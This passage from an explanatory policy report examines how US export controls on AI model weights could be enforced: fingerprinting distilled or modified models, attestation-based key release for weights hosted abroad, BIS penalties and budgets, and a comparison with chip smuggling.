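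Deciding whether distillation had happened was harder. The method detected 13 of the 19 cases. When the researchers took the true teacher off the list, the method produced no false positives if they had set the threshold with other students of the same teacher. With an unfamiliar teacher, it produced five false positives in 19 cases. In a separate trial on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. The leading American developers mostly hide their models' full reasoning, so the method is weakest in the cases that the US government complains about.

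*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only the text that models produce now, so it doesn't need the earlier version. Its method identified the documented teacher of every R1 descendant it evaluated, even after other groups had trained them further, though it too chooses from a list of candidates.

Investigators would want to compare both the models' weights and their answers. A start-up accused of holding stolen weights can claim that it only distilled the original model through a paid account. Matching weights would disprove that claim, but if only the answers match, it may well be true, and the weights may never have crossed a border.

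### When a modified copy is still the controlled item

A match shows that two models share a history, but whether an altered file is still the item that needed a licence is a legal question. No American court appears to have decided it for weights. The table lists average similarity scores from Tang and colleagues beside the likely answer under the wording of the 2025 rule. Unrelated models averaged 0.25.

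| Change to the copy | Similarity to the original | Still controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | Yes |
| Quantising | 0.88 | Yes |
| Pruning, which removes parts of the model | 0.91 | Probably, since the original training still counts |
| Merging with other models | 0.81 | Unclear |
| Distilling into a new model | Needs a different test | Only if the student passes the threshold itself |

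Merging makes it harder to tell whether a model is controlled. The EAR generally cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. Suppose the start-up averages the controlled weights equally with those of three published models. The controlled model makes up exactly 25% of the average, which does not exceed the general threshold. By market value, however, it makes up nearly all of the merged model, because the other three are free to download. BIS would have to say which calculation applies.

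A model pruned to a fifth of its size may be weaker than one anyone can download, but it would still need a licence because the original model's training operations would count as its own. A rule could exempt pruned copies once the holder shows that they are no more dangerous than published models, as BIS tried to do for unpruned models in 2025.

Two companies' models can also match innocently, because both started from the same published model. Zhu and colleagues' method cannot distinguish this from a case where one company's model was derived from the other's. For example, they confirmed that the leaked Mistral model Miqu derives from Meta's Llama 2, as Mistral's head had said. A match between Miqu and another company's model could therefore mean only that both began with Llama 2. Examiners also have to compare the suspect model with the published models it may have come from.

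Even a perfect match doesn't show who sent the file or when. The start-up may have bought it from a thief, in which case the developer broke no export rule, or may have received it before the rule took effect. A developer can narrow down the source by putting a slightly different hidden mark in each customer's copy. Mistral's head described the leaked Miqu copy as watermarked. Later training may damage such a mark, so investigators would still want the register and the logs.

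### Copies hosted abroad

Conditions on a foreign data centre can make a breach harder to commit and easier to notice. The simplest condition is to require encrypted storage. Since 2016 the EAR have not treated storing technology abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, except in Russia and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. If giving someone the technology would require a licence, giving them the key does too.

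Encryption alone protects only a stored file, because a server must decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips, including Nvidia's since the H100, can do this in protected memory that the data centre's own staff are not supposed to be able to read. The developer keeps the key at home and releases it in stages:

1. The server abroad starts up, and its chip signs a report on its identity and the software it is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built in.
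2. The developer's computer in the United States checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list.
3. If both are in order, it sends the key in a form that only that chip can read.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The developer gets a record of every machine that has run the model, and it can refuse the key to a server that has moved or changed. But physical access to the server weakens this protection. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys that Intel's and AMD's protected systems use to vouch for their reports, and they showed that it undermined Nvidia's protection too. A host government with a good laboratory could presumably do at least as much.

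Inspectors can look for tampering if the contract gives the developer audit rights, or if BIS makes them a condition of a licence. Both routes depend on the host state, which issues the inspectors' visas and can order a local company to refuse them entry. Under a policy in place since 2022, BIS can begin to restrict a company if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days it can move to put the company on the Entity List, but a hostile host would have copied the weights long before then.

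| Condition | While the host state cooperates | Once it stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Protects stored copies | Still protects them, if the key stayed abroad |
| Keys only for approved machines | Shows where the model runs | Developer can refuse new keys; the state can attack running servers |
| Audits | Can find tampering and extra copies | Inspectors can't get in |
| Promise to delete | A log shows that one copy is gone | Nobody can check for others |

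The threat to withhold keys still gives a state that wants to remain a customer a reason to comply. Withholding them would cut the host off from upgrades and, unless the state had already extracted the weights, from the current model after a restart. A state that had decided to break with Washington would therefore extract the weights before announcing its decision.

### Penalties and the people who impose them

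BIS can fine a company roughly $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher, for each civil violation, and it does not have to prove intent. A wilful breach is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar an offender from American exports altogether.

The developer that sold its weights for $40 million would therefore risk a civil fine of $80 million. If it thought BIS had a one in four chance of catching it, the expected fine would be $20 million, half of what it earned. The fine deters only if the chance of detection is above one in two. A large developer has far more to lose from an export ban or from its executives going to prison than a trading company with no other business does. If a company sends weights to its own subsidiary for free, officials would first have to argue about what the transaction was worth.

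BIS has become much more willing to impose large penalties. Kessler (2026) told the House in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that penalties totalled $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. One recent case is a useful precedent for weights because it concerned software. Cadence, an American maker of chip design programs, received a $95 million administrative penalty because its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a military university through a front organisation between 2015 and 2021. The company settled only in 2025, by which time a model's weights would have been obsolete several times over.

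Kessler told the House that BIS's enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. He asked to increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million in the 2026 financial year to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and its officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives a budget of $235 million for the whole agency and a request for $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a bill that would provide $414.2 million.

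BIS may be shorter of expertise than of money. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* notes that the request includes 38 specialised engineers, who would help decide licences and appear as technical witnesses in criminal cases. A prosecution over weights would need such a witness to explain a fingerprint test to a jury. According to Miller & Chevalier, the agency has lost experienced staff and become slower at processing licences. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* says that official training and outreach have also slowed, which matters because the control relies on developers to classify their own models correctly.

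### Comparison with smuggled chips

Chip smugglers leave physical evidence. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and agents could seize the chips. Kessler cites another indictment, which accuses three people of diverting servers worth billions of dollars through South-East Asia. Moving that many servers requires freight companies and warehouses, and running them takes a lot of electricity.

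Even so, large diversions can go on for a long time. US officials are still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. If officials can't quickly locate racks of servers, they are unlikely to do better with model weights, which can be copied to a portable drive.

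Partial enforcement is also less effective for weights than for chips. If BIS stops nine out of ten smuggled chips, the buyer gets only a tenth of the computing power it wanted, but BIS has to stop every copy of a model because the buyer needs only one.

Weights are easier to police than chips in one important way, because only a few companies hold the weights of leading American closed models. Nvidia's chips pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies to thousands of owners. Suppose that ten developers each kept copies of their weights at five foreign sites. Visiting every site once a quarter would take 200 visits a year, or eight for each of the 25 officials that BIS has abroad. Those officials have other work, but the task is manageable, unlike inspecting every buyer of chips that often.

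The visits would cover only the copies that developers had registered. To find an unregistered one, officials would depend on an informant, an intelligence report, or a holder careless enough to let outsiders test the model.
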